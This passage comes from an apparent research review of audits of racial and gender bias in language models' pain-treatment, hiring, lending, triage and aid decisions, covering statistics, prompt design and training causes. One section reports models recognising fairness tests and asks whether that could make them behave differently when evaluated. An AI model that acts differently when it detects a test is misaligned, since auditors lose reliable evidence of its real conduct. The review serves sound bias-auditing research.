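The second study added the 50 open Q-Pain cases, which a clinician had written, and extended the test to 17 models. These included GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and open models from Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and others. Some ran both with and without reasoning, or at both low and high effort, which made 24 configurations. The models gave 58,080 responses, of which 70 were invalid. The Q-Pain cases used ten names for each group, so one unusual name affected the results less than the name Greg Baker did in the first study.

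None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after a correction for the whole study, but 672 of them could not have done so. They used only the original six cases, for which the smallest possible *p*-value is 0.031, far too large to survive such a correction. Correcting for only the other 714 comparisons, which used the Q-Pain cases, would also have left no significant result.

Pain ratings were statistically indistinguishable, and equivalence tests showed that they were also similar, with every difference in the study within one point on the ten-point scale. That is a wide margin, about half the change that research on chronic pain treats as clinically important. On the Q-Pain cases, 237 of 238 differences were also within a quarter of a point.

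The evidence on opioids improved but remained weaker. The models decided whether to offer an opioid and, if so, at the low or high dose.

| Margin | Differences in offering an opioid within the margin | Differences in giving the high dose within the margin |
|---|---|---|
| ±10 percentage points | 229 of 238 | 222 of 238 |
| ±5 percentage points | 170 of 238 | 118 of 238 |

The study therefore could not rule out a gap of more than 5 points for half of the dose comparisons. The Q-Pain cases are also not ideal for finding such a gap. The clinician's reference answer is to offer the low dose in all 50 cases, and nine of the 17 configurations tested on them offered white men an opioid at least 95 per cent of the time. A model's bias may have little effect on decisions this clear. The cases also cannot show whether a model would give opioids to one group when it should withhold them.

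Young and Matthews also applied a less strict standard, correcting for the seven comparisons within each test, and six differences met it. All six favoured Black patients over white men and came from prompts that stated the patient's race. For example, with reasoning on, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offered an opioid to Black men and women about 10 percentage points more often than to white men. The typical difference across all configurations was tiny. Black patients' median advantage in pain ratings was 0.03 points when prompts stated race and 0.02 when they used names.

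Neither study was preregistered, and Young and Matthews wrote their hypotheses after seeing the results of the first study. They also asked for short, structured answers, and bias could have more room to appear in longer notes and free-text recommendations.

### Differences between models

On the Q-Pain cases, the share of responses that recommended the high opioid dose differed much more between models than between patients within any one model. The table shows what changed this share.

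| What changed | Change in high-dose recommendations |
|---|---|
| The patient's race or sex | Up to about 10 percentage points, never significant after correction |
| Reasoning, in GLM-4.6 and gpt-oss 120B | 12 to 19 points |
| The copy of Gemma 3 12B and the service running it | 23 to 25 points |
| The model | 87 points, from 6 to 93 per cent for white men |

The two copies of Gemma had the same underlying weights, but one was a compressed version on a local computer and the other was a more precise version from a commercial service. The software and prompt format also differed, so the compression may not explain the difference in results. Either way, a hospital that audited one copy would not know what the other would prescribe.

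These differences are not demographic bias, since a model that gives everyone the high dose treats all groups alike. But if hospitals with mostly Black patients used one model and hospitals with mostly white patients used another, the two groups could receive very different doses even though both models had passed a correspondence audit.

### How far do the results conflict?

Audits that explicitly state the patient's race disagree more about the size of the racial difference than about its direction. Omar and colleagues found that models recommended more intervention for patients labelled as Black. Lee and colleagues found that five models gave Black patients higher priority, and the few differences that stood out in Young and Matthews's audit also favoured Black patients. These findings do not resemble the undertreatment of Black patients by human clinicians. But additional care can also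 do harm, for example when an invasive procedure is unnecessary.

Jarrett and colleagues found that race caused no harmful change in triage, which is compatible with these results. They looked for changes that were bad for patients, whereas Omar and colleagues counted any difference in recommendations. A model that moved some Black patients up the queue could therefore show a racial gap in the Omar audit and no harm in the Jarrett audit.

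The evidence on social circumstances is more worrying. Homelessness affected decisions in both of these audits, and income affected them in the audits by Omar and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues. Insurance affected decisions by the Chinese models but not those in the triage audit by Jarrett and colleagues. An audit limited to race and sex would miss these effects and would not address the hardest question about them, which is how much a patient's circumstances should influence care.

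Young and Matthews suggest that instruction training and preference tuning have removed the most direct form of racial bias in pain assessment. Results from GPT-3 onwards are consistent with this, but the studies used different cases, questions and methods. Lee and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving every model the same patients. The two newest models they tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini, were the only ones without a significant racial difference. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, though, and o3-mini also differs from the older models in being trained to reason.

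The null result for pain may not extend to other medical decisions or to larger models. The proprietary models Young and Matthews tested were their developers' smaller, cheaper versions, and the audit did not vary age, income, housing or insurance. A hospital that wanted to use a model for triage would need to test that model with the settings it would use, the kind of notes its staff write, and many more borderline cases than the pain audit had.

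## How far does the result depend on the way the audit asks?

The design of an audit's prompts can change the size of a gap, and possibly which group it favours. The clearest evidence is a 2025 study in which adding an employer's description of itself to a hiring prompt raised average racial gaps from 2 percentage points or less to as much as 12. The evidence on question format is weaker. In one 2026 audit, models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time and penalised some of them when ranking them together, but a later audit of hiring, lending and triage did not find this reversal. Models also tend to identify a side-by-side comparison of identical applications as a test and rank everyone equally, so the auditor can't measure a gap.

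### Rating one at a time or ranking together

In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) asked 14 models to judge appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education costs. Names in the 75 hand-written appeals signalled four racial groups and two genders. In the rating task, a model saw one appeal and gave it a priority from 1 to 5. In the ranking task, it put two, four or five appeals in order. The table shows how each group fared compared with white claimants. An asterisk marks a 95 per cent confidence interval that excludes zero.

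| Claimants | Rating, in points | Ranking, in positions |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.09* | No significant difference |
| Hispanic | +0.06* | −0.044 |
| Asian | +0.05* | −0.067* |

Asian claimants were the only group that did significantly better than white claimants in one format and significantly worse in the other. A rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that neither result would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for the eight comparisons of race and gender in the two tasks. The effect is also small, since a penalty of 0.067 positions means losing one place in every 15 rankings.

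Lukk argues that differences in format could explain why earlier audits disagreed. This is plausible because comparing people may bring out associations that a model does not apply when it judges one person alone. But format cannot explain every disagreement, since Armstrong et al. and Gaebler et al. both had GPT-3.5 rate candidates one at a time and found gaps in opposite directions.

Changing the format can also change one group's position but not another's. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Chinese men most often came top, both when models compared two résumés directly and when they scored résumés and drew up a shortlist. Indian candidates did worst in the direct comparisons, but Malay women did worst in the shortlists.

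Lukk also had the models divide $10,000 among the claimants. When the appeals were identical except for the names, the typical model always gave everyone the same amount. In a disguised version, each claimant had a different appeal, and the appeals rotated so that each one appeared equally often with every racial group. In this version, the typical model split the money equally in only 2 per cent of cases, and the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121.

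Part of that increase may be noise. The averages ignore the direction of each model's gap, so chance differences add up instead of cancelling out. These differences arise when a model judges different appeals, but not when it splits the money equally.

*AgentFairBench* describes the related mistake of comparing the gap between the best and worst of six groups with the difference between two identical runs. Even with no bias, the highest and lowest of six random numbers are on average 2.25 times as far apart as two random numbers. An earlier draft of the paper treated a ratio of about 2.4 as a substantial disparity.

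### A test in hiring, lending and triage

In September 2026, Vohra and Ravikiran reported a test of whether the reversal extends beyond charitable aid. They sent 40,726 requests to three commercial models (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra) and two open ones (Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3). They combined 12 profiles each for hiring, lending and triage from *AgentFairBench* with the 40 names Lukk had used. The models rated single applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four applications. The researchers compared Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with white applicants, and women with men. They made these four comparisons for each of the three formats and three kinds of decision, 36 in total.

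None of the 36 results remained significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. The main test, which Vohra and Ravikiran had fixed in advance, was whether the gap between Black and white job applicants differed between rating and ranking. The estimated change was 0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to +0.17. They acknowledge that this interval is wide enough to include a reversal of the size found in charitable aid.

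The ratings are more precise, and they do not show perfect equality.

| Decision | Rating advantage for Black applicants, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 0.047 | 0.002 to 0.092 |
| Lending | 0.045 | 0.016 to 0.074 |
| Triage | 0.003 | −0.015 to 0.021 |

The hiring and lending results would each be significant if tested alone, but neither is significant after the correction. Both are compatible with a small advantage for Black applicants, about half the size of the advantage in charitable aid. An equivalence test limits the hiring advantage to 0.084 points, just inside the 0.090 margin that Vohra and Ravikiran took from the aid audit. *AgentFairBench* similarly found small differences in hiring scores, and white men's names scored lowest in every result that remained significant after correction.

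For rankings, the equivalence test described earlier ruled out a penalty of 0.067 positions for Black job applicants, but the lending and triage results were too imprecise to rule one out. That margin comes from the penalty Lukk found for Asian claimants. The aid audit found no significant ranking penalty for Black claimants, so the hiring test does not show whether Asian applicants face one.

Vohra and Ravikiran also ran the original aid appeals on their five models. Ratings again favoured Black claimants, by 0.193 points, and rankings again disfavoured Asian claimants, by 0.064 positions, but both intervals include zero. The results fit the idea that something about the aid appeals causes the reversal, but they do not establish it.

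The two audits also differed on tied ranks, which Vohra and Ravikiran allowed and Lukk did not. When a model has to rank one of two equal claimants higher, its choice may reflect a slight preference that might not affect the ranking if ties were allowed. This probably does not explain the whole difference in results. Models had much less reason to tie claimants whose appeals differed, yet the penalty for Asian claimants was larger in that case, at 0.075 positions compared with 0.050 when the appeals were identical.

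Smaller changes to the question had no clear effect. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked for some answers as function calls, the structured replies that software uses, the hiring gap was 1.5 percentage points, with an interval from −1.2 to +4.2. They also tried two rewordings of the hiring instructions. With one, Black applicants averaged 3.01 points and white applicants 3.43, which looked like a large reversal.

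The cause was a mistake in assigning names. Black names had gone to weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 points under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for those with white names. When every group had the same applications, neither rewording changed the gap by more than about 0.01 points.

### The effect of being listed first

In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, the applicant listed first gained an average of 0.11 positions (interval 0.03 to 0.18), or about one place in every nine rankings. That is 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic difference in the rankings. The gap between the two is not statistically clear, so the data do not show that listing order matters more than demographics.

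Rozado's paired choices also showed a preference for the candidate listed first. Rotating the order of candidates protects an audit from this effect, but it could still create a demographic gap in real hiring. If an employer's software lists applicants alphabetically, surnames such as Chen and Garcia come near the top and Washington and Williams near the bottom, so a preference for the first candidate would favour some groups over others.

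A model's choice can depend on the candidates' labels as well as their positions. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) tested systems that pick the best match from a list of lettered résumés. One system did especially well when the right résumé came first, but shuffling the letters showed that this was largely due to a preference for the letter A. An auditor who rotates the order of the candidates therefore needs to rotate their labels separately.

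### Why ties between identical applications are uninformative

In Vohra and Ravikiran's simplest ranking test, the four applications were identical except for names from four racial groups. The models gave all four the same rank every time. To check whether the ties were specific to race, the researchers used four names from the same group and varied only a hobby or a neighbourhood. The models tied all of those applications too.

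A model with no racial preference would rate identical applications equally. So would a model whose preference is too weak to outweigh the obvious match between the texts, or one that does not act on its preference when the task looks like a test. All three would produce the same data, so the ties are not evidence of fairness or of concealed bias.

The equal splits in the aid audit raise the same problem. When appeals differed in the cause of the claimant's need instead of race, models almost never split the money equally. Lukk infers from this that equal splitting is specific to attributes such as race and gender. But a model may treat losing a job through drinking as a reason to give someone less money. The hobby test is the better comparison because a hobby gives no such reason, and it suggests that models also treat people equally when they differ in other irrelevant ways.

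An auditor can restore the measurement by giving the model applications of different quality. The names have to rotate so that each group has every level of quality and every place in the list equally often. Both audits used arrangements of this kind, known as Graeco-Latin squares. Here is one with four applications:

| Ranking | Listed first | Listed second | Listed third | Listed fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
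| 1 | White, strongest | Black, good | Hispanic, fair | Asian, weakest |
| 2 | Black, fair | White, weakest | Asian, strongest | Hispanic, good |
| 3 | Hispanic, weakest | Asian, fair | White, good | Black, strongest |
| 4 | Asian, good | Hispanic, strongest | Black, weakest | White, fair |

A model that ranks only by quality puts each group first, second, third and fourth once each, for an average rank of 2.5. If a model makes one exception, putting the fair Hispanic applicant ahead of the good Black applicant in the first ranking, the average rank becomes 2.75 for Black applicants and 2.25 for Hispanic ones, where a lower number is better. The auditor can see this difference by averaging over the whole set, even though no single ranking looks like a test of race.

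The applications must also be fairly close in quality. If each is far better than the next, a slight preference cannot change the order, so the audit will find no gap.

Vohra and Ravikiran also ran a placebo version, in which the applications varied in quality but all four names came from the same demographic group. They sorted these names into artificial groups and compared the groups' ranks. Because these groups have no demographic meaning, the comparison shows how often the method finds a difference where none exists.

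### Did the models recognise the test?

In a separate session, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model a request it had answered earlier and asked what the request was for. One version of the question offered five possible purposes, including a test of fairness or demographic bias, and the other let the model answer in its own words. The table shows how often the models identified the request as a fairness or bias test.

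| What the model had ranked | Multiple choice | Own words |
|---|---|---|
| Identical applications, four racial groups | 100% | 89% |
| Identical applications, different hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 89% |
| Applications of varying quality, four racial groups | 70% | 2% |
| Applications of varying quality, one demographic group (placebo) | 74% | 5% |

The multiple-choice question seems to have led models to answer that the task was a fairness test. They chose that answer for 74 per cent of the placebo rankings, which contained no demographic contrast. For single applications, the rate ranged from 10 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 to 96 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the models answered in their own words, they never described the single-application tasks as fairness tests.

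The open-ended question has the opposite weakness, because a model might detect a test without mentioning it. The researchers also scored the answers with a list of keywords that nobody had checked independently. Even so, the results from both versions indicate that models usually recognise the plain comparison of identical applications as a test. The results do not show that this recognition changed any ranking, because the models answered the question after ranking the applications.

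Other research gives some reason to suspect that the form of the prompt could affect the result. Lukk cites work by Bufan Gao and Elisa Kreiss in which prompts that resembled an evaluation led to more desirable answers about gender. Shafiei and colleagues found more decisions against the person described when a puzzle replaced the stated race and gender, although the puzzle itself may have affected the decisions.

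If models show less bias because they recognize the test, any large bias should appear when the test is disguised. The disguised rankings from Vohra and Ravikiran show no such bias against Black job applicants and put a fairly tight limit on how large it could be. The rankings are much less precise for other groups and decisions.

### Company descriptions and strict selection

Karvonen and Marks changed the setting of the decision. They used 111 real information technology résumés and asked whether each candidate should get an interview. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, from a short reminder that discrimination is illegal to a long statement of fairness principles. In the realistic version, they added a description of an employer's culture copied from its public careers page.

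The table is calculated from their published results for yes-or-no answers, averaged over the four instructions. A positive gap means the model favoured Black candidates.

| Model | Approved, simple prompt | Approved, with Meta's description | Gap, simple prompt | Gap, with Meta's description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 87% | 40% | +1.9 | +11.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 86% | 53% | −0.7 | +10.3 |
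| Claude 4 Sonnet | 84% | 68% | +1.1 | +8.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80% | 49% | +0.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 59% | +1.1 | +6.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93% | 83% | +0.5 | +3.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 95% | 80% | +0.5 | +2.1 |

Meta's description increased the gap in every model. The gender gaps also generally favoured women, though most were smaller. GPT-4o favoured women by nearly 4 points even with simple prompts, so the claim that such prompts show almost no bias does not hold for that model.

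The description also made the models stricter, which left more room for a gap and explains part of the increase. If race had affected Mistral's log odds of approval as much in the simple prompt as it did with Meta's description, the simple prompt would have produced a gap of about 5 points. The actual gap was 1.9 points, so the description seems to have strengthened the effect of race as well as making it easier to see.

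Karvonen and Marks suspected that phrases about diversity in Meta's description had caused the gaps, but removing those phrases made little difference. Descriptions of Palantir and General Motors also produced gaps in favour of Black and female candidates. The wording of the instruction against bias mattered more. With Meta's description, Mistral's racial gap ranged from 4.1 points under one instruction to 14.9 under another.

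When models were asked to write a short explanation before answering, the average racial gaps in three commercial models fell to between 0 and 4 points with Meta's description, but approval rates also rose to 80 per cent or more. The researchers then told the models to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10 per cent. Approval rates fell, and the gaps returned to between 5 and 8 points. Under one instruction, GPT-4o approved 12.6 per cent of Black candidates and 6.3 per cent of white ones. Although the gap was only 6.3 points, Black candidates were twice as likely to get an interview.

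The published margins of error are probably too narrow, because Karvonen and Marks combined the results from the four instructions as if they came from independent experiments, although all four used the same résumés. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain gaps that favour the same groups across so many models and several employers. Karvonen and Marks also did not test a version without an instruction, so the results do not show whether the instructions reduced the gaps.

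Gaps in favour of women also appear outside American prompts. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) set its audit in Japan and found that five models scored women's names an average of 0.16 points higher than men's. The difference was significant in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three others, but not in Llama 3.3 70B.

### Editing the model's internal representations

Since instructions had failed, Karvonen and Marks tried to remove the influence of race and gender inside the four open models. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. They gave each model short texts about people of different races and genders and recorded these numbers. The difference between the average numbers for texts about Black people and texts about white people is a direction that tracks race. They found a direction for gender in the same way.

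While the model judged a résumé, they reset its position along each direction to the midpoint between the two groups. For one direction, the calculation is

*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*)*u*.

Here *v* is the model's list of numbers, *u* is the direction, scaled to length 1, and *b* is the midpoint. *v* · *u* measures how far the list lies along the direction. Subtracting the difference between *v* · *u* and *b* along *u* moves the list to the midpoint and leaves everything at right angles to *u* unchanged.

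With Meta's description, the edit reduced Mistral's racial gap from 11.6 points in favour of Black candidates to 0.6 points in favour of white candidates, and Gemma 3 12B's gap from 10.3 points to 0.2. It also reduced gaps when a college affiliation signalled race, although the researchers had found the directions in texts that did not use colleges as cues.

Some of the individual results show more bias than the averages. With one instruction, the edited Gemma 3 12B still favoured women by 5.4 points, and with another it favoured men by 3.2 points. Some of this variation may be due to chance, since each result comes from only 111 résumés.

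Editing can also change a model's overall approval rate. Mistral's approval rate for Black candidates fell from 46 to 33 per cent, while its rate for white candidates hardly changed. Gemma 3 12B's overall approval rate rose from 53 to 67 per cent. The edit lowered the four models' scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by between 0.1 and 3.7 percentage points. It also requires access to the model's internal workings, which most companies that rent a commercial model do not have.

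### Why one audit found large gaps and the other did not

| | Karvonen and Marks | Vohra and Ravikiran |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 2025 | September 2026 |
| Models | GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and others | Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and three others |
| Hiring applications | 111 real résumés | 12 synthetic profiles |
| Cue | Name and pronouns | Name |
| Prompt | Employer's description or strict selection, with an instruction against bias | A few neutral sentences |
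| Black-white gap in hiring | Up to 12 points in interview rates | 0.2 points in shortlisting rates |

The 0.2-point gap is weak evidence of equal treatment, because the models' decisions on these 12 profiles hardly ever changed with the name. The ratings are a better test because they can show a small preference even when the candidate is not close to the cut-off. If candidates' scores follow a bell curve, Mistral's 11.6-point gap corresponds to about 0.3 standard deviations. The difference in Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring ratings was 0.04, with an upper limit of 0.07. Those ratings would easily have revealed an effect as large as Mistral's, so low sensitivity does not explain the disagreement.

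A difference in sensitivity explains the apparent conflict between Vohra and Ravikiran's audit of Qwen3.5 and Gao and colleagues' audit of the same model. Gao and colleagues found a significant gap of 1.04 percentage points in favour of Black candidates, or about 0.03 standard deviations. Vohra and Ravikiran's estimate is also 0.03, but its interval just reaches zero. Only Gao and colleagues' audit, with 24,024 pairs, was large enough to distinguish an effect this small from chance.

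That leaves the prompts, the models and the pronouns as possible reasons for the difference between the 2025 and 2026 results. The prompts are a strong candidate, because the older models also had racial gaps of 2 points or less when the prompt was simple. Newer models may have improved as well, but a test with short, neutral prompts cannot show this. Testing it would require running the 2025 prompts, with their company descriptions and strict selection, on the 2026 models.

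### What to vary and what to report

An auditor testing a particular product should copy its full prompt, including any description of the employer and any limit on how many candidates can succeed. She should also use the product's format, so a system that ranks candidates needs a ranking test. A general claim about a model requires tests under a wider range of conditions.

| What to vary | What to report |
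|---|---|
| Format: rating, yes-or-no decision, ranking | The gap in each format separately, and how often the model gives ties |
| Order and labels of candidates | The effect of being listed first or labelled A |
| Quality of the applications in a ranking | The gap between the artificial groups in a placebo test |
| Setting: short prompt, full company prompt, lenient and strict selection | The approval rate next to every gap |
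| Wording of the question about the test's purpose | Recognition rates for both wordings, including on placebo rankings |

Without approval rates, a reader cannot tell whether a small gap means equal treatment or a model that approves nearly everyone. The auditor should check that the groups have equally strong applications in every part of the audit, including side tests, because the false reversal described above came from one. The auditor should also rerun identical prompts in each setting, because a longer prompt may make the answers more or less stable.

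Testing every combination of three formats, two company descriptions and two levels of selectivity would take 12 versions of the audit. If each version uses the 1,140 pairs needed to detect a 2-point gap in a fairly consistent model, the total is 13,680 pairs, or 27,360 calls, before any correction for multiple tests. An auditor with a smaller budget could use the version closest to the real product as her main test and run the others at a smaller scale, stating the smallest gap each could detect.

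## Why do many preference-tuned models favour groups that human employers disfavoured?

The most likely cause is that examples meant to train racism and sexism out of a model also shift its decisions about people, but no experiment has isolated their effect. In comparisons of models before and after preference tuning, the tuning often strengthened a preference for women and Black candidates. However, much of the preference for women was already present, and the effect on race was inconsistent when a prompt gave only a name.

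### What needs explaining

The reversal concerns race more than gender. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compares language models with the human employers in a meta-analysis of 169 correspondence experiments. The employers gave Black applicants 32 per cent fewer positive responses than equally qualified white applicants, a large gap that models favouring Black candidates reverse. But they gave women 4 per cent more positive responses than men, so models that favour women exaggerate a small preference employers already had.

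Arcuschin and colleagues searched for biases in language models' hiring, loan and admission decisions. All 22 gender biases they found favoured women, and all 21 racial biases favoured minorities.

It is hard to say in advance whether training on human writing will make a model favour or disfavour the groups that employers disfavoured. The model might copy employers' habits, but the writing also includes condemnations of discrimination and companies' promises to recruit more widely.

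In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin and colleagues speculate about two causes of the pattern they found in Claude 2. The people who rated the model's answers may have had different preferences from the median American voter, or training examples against racism and sexism may have taught the model a general preference for the groups those examples defended. Arcuschin and colleagues call the second explanation overcorrection. Diversity language in the pretraining text might also create the preference, or models might answer differently when a prompt looks like a fairness test.

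| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Raters' preferences | The gap appears during preference tuning and depends on who the raters are |
| Training against racism and sexism that generalises too far | The gap appears when developers add those examples, and mainly favours the groups they cover |
| Diversity language in pretraining text | The gap exists before any later training |
| Recognition of a fairness test | The gap is largest when the test is obvious |

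### The same model before and after post-training

The most direct evidence comes from comparing a base model, which has only been pretrained, with the finished version. Post-training is everything the developer does in between. It usually includes preference tuning and supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers.

Wang and colleagues compared ten such pairs from the Llama, Qwen and Olmo families. They built candidate profiles for 177 occupations from US labour statistics, and stated each candidate's gender, race and disability status near the top of the résumé. Each model made 70,800 choices between two candidates with different qualifications. A regression separated the effect of each demographic label from the effects of education, experience, grades and skills. The table shows the results as a candidate's chance of being chosen over an equally qualified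 rival.

| Candidate and rival | Base models | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Woman against man | 50.6% | 53.2% |
| Black against white | 50.5% | 52.4% |
| Disabled against non-disabled | 49.1% | 47.8% |

Wang and colleagues report that post-training increased the advantage for women by 396 per cent and for Black candidates by 413 per cent. These percentages are large partly because the advantages were tiny in the base models. The base models also barely distinguished strong candidates from weak ones, and post-training raised the weight given to every qualification by 235 to 352 per cent.

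A fairer comparison measures the demographic effects relative to those of qualifications. Being a woman had about the same effect as 1.2 extra years of education in the base models and 1.3 in the finished ones. For being Black, the equivalent rose from 0.9 years to 1.0. Relative to the other qualifications, these two advantages grew by between a sixth and a half, while the disability penalty shrank. Most of the amplification therefore came from the models becoming more decisive overall.

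An applicant is affected by the final gap, whatever produced it. But as evidence about causes, these results suggest that pretraining supplied much of the direction and post-training gave it more influence on decisions. (A recent base model is not a pure record of human writing, though, since its training text can include answers from earlier chatbots.)

A second comparison found a much less regular pattern. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested one pair of models from each of ten developers. Names signalled race and gender, and graduation dates signalled age. For 76 occupations, each model repeatedly chose between two candidates, one of whom appeared under eight different identities. The test took 121,600 calls per model version. The table gives the advantage in percentage points, rounded to whole numbers.

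| Model | Black over white, base | Black over white, finished | Women over men, base | Women over men, finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ernie 4.5 | +3 | 0 | +3 | 0 |
| Falcon H1 | 0 | 0 | +6 | +5 |
| Gemma 3 | −7 | 0 | +1 | +4 |
| GLM 4 | +4 | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| Granite 4 | −6 | +1 | 0 | +4 |
| Ministral 3 | +1 | +1 | +2 | +2 |
| Moonlight | 0 | +5 | +1 | +1 |
| Nemotron Nano 3 | +1 | 0 | +3 | +10 |
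| Olmo 3 | +2 | 0 | +3 | +2 |
| Qwen 3.5 | −1 | +1 | 0 | +2 |

On average, post-training moved decisions 1.5 points towards Black candidates. But it raised their advantage in four models, lowered it in four and left it about the same in two. Without Gemma 3 and Granite 4, the average change is close to zero. Qualifications had almost no effect on the choices of the base versions of those two models, so their bias against Black names may be weak evidence of how they would judge a candidate.

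The preference for women is steadier. It averaged 2.0 points in the base models and 3.1 in the finished ones, so about two-thirds of it existed before post-training. Nemotron accounts for more than half of the increase.

The average size of the change is fairly similar in the two studies, but its consistency differs. Near an even choice, Wang and colleagues' estimates amount to about 2 points for race and 2.5 for gender. One likely reason for the difference in consistency is the demographic cue, since Wang and colleagues stated race outright. In Tamkin and colleagues' test, Claude 2's preference for Black people was no longer statistically significant when names replaced labels. The choice of models also matters, because the ten pairs come from three families and so are not ten independent tests.

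### Which part of post-training matters?

The Allen Institute for AI, which develops Olmo, publishes versions of the model from several points in its training. Bone and colleagues ran their hiring test on four of them.

| Advantage in percentage points | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference tuning | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black over white | +2.0 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
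| Women over men | +2.6 | +2.6 | +2.3 | +2.4 |
| Older over younger | −5.1 | −10.1 | −9.4 | −9.3 |

Preference tuning changed almost nothing in this model, which is evidence that raters' preferences did not cause its bias. They could still be the cause in GPT-4o or Claude, whose developers used different data. People's preferences can also enter a model through the example answers that a developer chooses for supervised fine-tuning.

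*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) tested versions of Olmo 3 on a different task, inferring the gender of a person in a given occupation. Compared with the base model, the odds of inferring a woman were 2.31 times as high after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times after preference tuning and 3.14 times in the final version. Most of that shift also came from supervised fine-tuning. Yet the advantage for women in the hiring test did not grow, so a model can become more likely to infer that a worker is a woman without selecting more women.

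Other work suggests that raters influence a model, but only narrowly. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) trained models on feedback from different groups of people. Feedback from liberals produced higher scores for emotional awareness than feedback from conservatives, and feedback from women produced less toxic answers than feedback from men. But training on one of these qualities had no significant effect on the other. If that holds more widely, raters' preferences would affect a model's hiring decisions only if they had judged answers about job candidates or a closely related subject.

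The effects of training against bias seem to spread more easily. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026), training three models to avoid gender bias also improved their accuracy on questions about every other sensitive attribute tested. This supports the overcorrection account's claim that such training affects more than its target. It doesn't support the next step, that the training creates a new preference, because the models became more accurate instead.

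### Why not disability or age?

An explanation also has to account for the fact that models have evidently not learned to favour every group that discrimination law protects. Finished models disfavoured disabled candidates in Wang and colleagues' test, and post-training lowered the selection rate of older candidates in eight of Bone and colleagues' ten models.

Wang and colleagues looked for the reason in Olmo 3's public training examples. About 110,000 of the 2.15 million examples for supervised fine-tuning concern safety. Among these, disability comes up nearly as often as gender or race, but examples that argue for a group's equality are 34 per cent rarer for disability than for gender, and 40 per cent rarer than for race. The researchers also measured how each label affected the model's internal activity. At the final layer, post-training had moved the effects of "female" and "Black"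 towards selection and the effect of "disabled" slightly away from it.

We would expect this pattern if models favour the groups their training examples defend. But the evidence is an imperfect correlation across three groups in one family of models. Arguments for equality are more common for race than for gender, yet post-training increased women's advantage more across the ten pairs. When names instead of labels signalled race, Olmo's advantage for Black candidates disappeared at the training stage that uses these examples.

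Arcuschin and colleagues also suggest checking whether a preference for women holds in stereotypically male jobs. Wang and colleagues' results allow this check. In their base models, the advantage for women rose from nearly zero in the occupations with the smallest share of women to about 1.3 percentage points in those with the largest. Post-training added roughly 2.5 points across the whole range. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* also found a general shift towards women on top of unchanged stereotypes. A broad lesson about women could produce this pattern, whereas a model that had only learned to correct stereotypes should have shifted most in male-dominated jobs.

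### Diversity language and fairness tests

When Karvonen and Marks removed the diversity phrases from Meta's description, the gaps they found hardly changed, so those phrases probably did not cause the gaps. This experiment does not test the effect of similar language in pretraining, because a model has learned from that text before anyone writes a prompt.

Base models are better evidence about pretraining. Seven of Bone and colleagues' ten base models significantly favoured women and none favoured men, which fits the idea that pretraining text itself creates a preference. For race, five favoured Black names and three favoured white ones. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) likewise found that post-training raised the expertise that models associated with people but mostly left the order of demographic groups unchanged. An exception was Gemma 2 9B, whose post-trained version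 gave white people lower scores.

Models' ability to recognise a fairness test does not explain the direction of the gaps well. If it were the main cause, the most obvious tests should produce the largest gaps, but Karvonen and Marks found larger gaps in realistic prompts than in simple ones. Explicit racial labels do tend to produce larger gaps than names, but this could be because a label is a stronger signal of race.

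### Why release dates cannot identify the cause

Gao and colleagues attribute the change in the direction of bias after 2023 to successive generations of post-training. Their evidence fits that account, but GPT-3.5, the only model that favoured white names, had also been preference-tuned, so preference tuning alone does not guarantee a reversal. Their evidence also includes only one model from 2023, so the effect of its date cannot be separated from the effects of its developer, size or pretraining data.

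Comparisons within one family remove only some of these differences. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gap in favour of Black names, while Llama 3.3 70B, released four months later, had almost none. The 70B model is also about nine times larger, so its size could explain the smaller gap as well as its later release could.

The race and gender gaps need not move together. Between Anthropic's small models Claude 3 Haiku and Claude Haiku 4.5, the large advantage for women almost disappeared, while the small one for Black candidates did not shrink. If both gaps had a single cause, they should usually move in the same direction. As noted earlier, the correlation between the two gaps in Gao and colleagues' audit disappears when GPT-3.5 is excluded. In Bone and colleagues' rounded figures, changes in the two gaps correlate at about 0.4, but ten pairs are too few to distinguish that from zero.

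Comparing a base model with its finished version holds size and pretraining data fixed, but doesn't separate the effects of the different parts of post-training. A researcher could isolate the effect of the examples against racism and sexism by training the same base model with and without them, then auditing both versions. This is possible with Olmo because its training data are public.

### Is the gap an error to remove?

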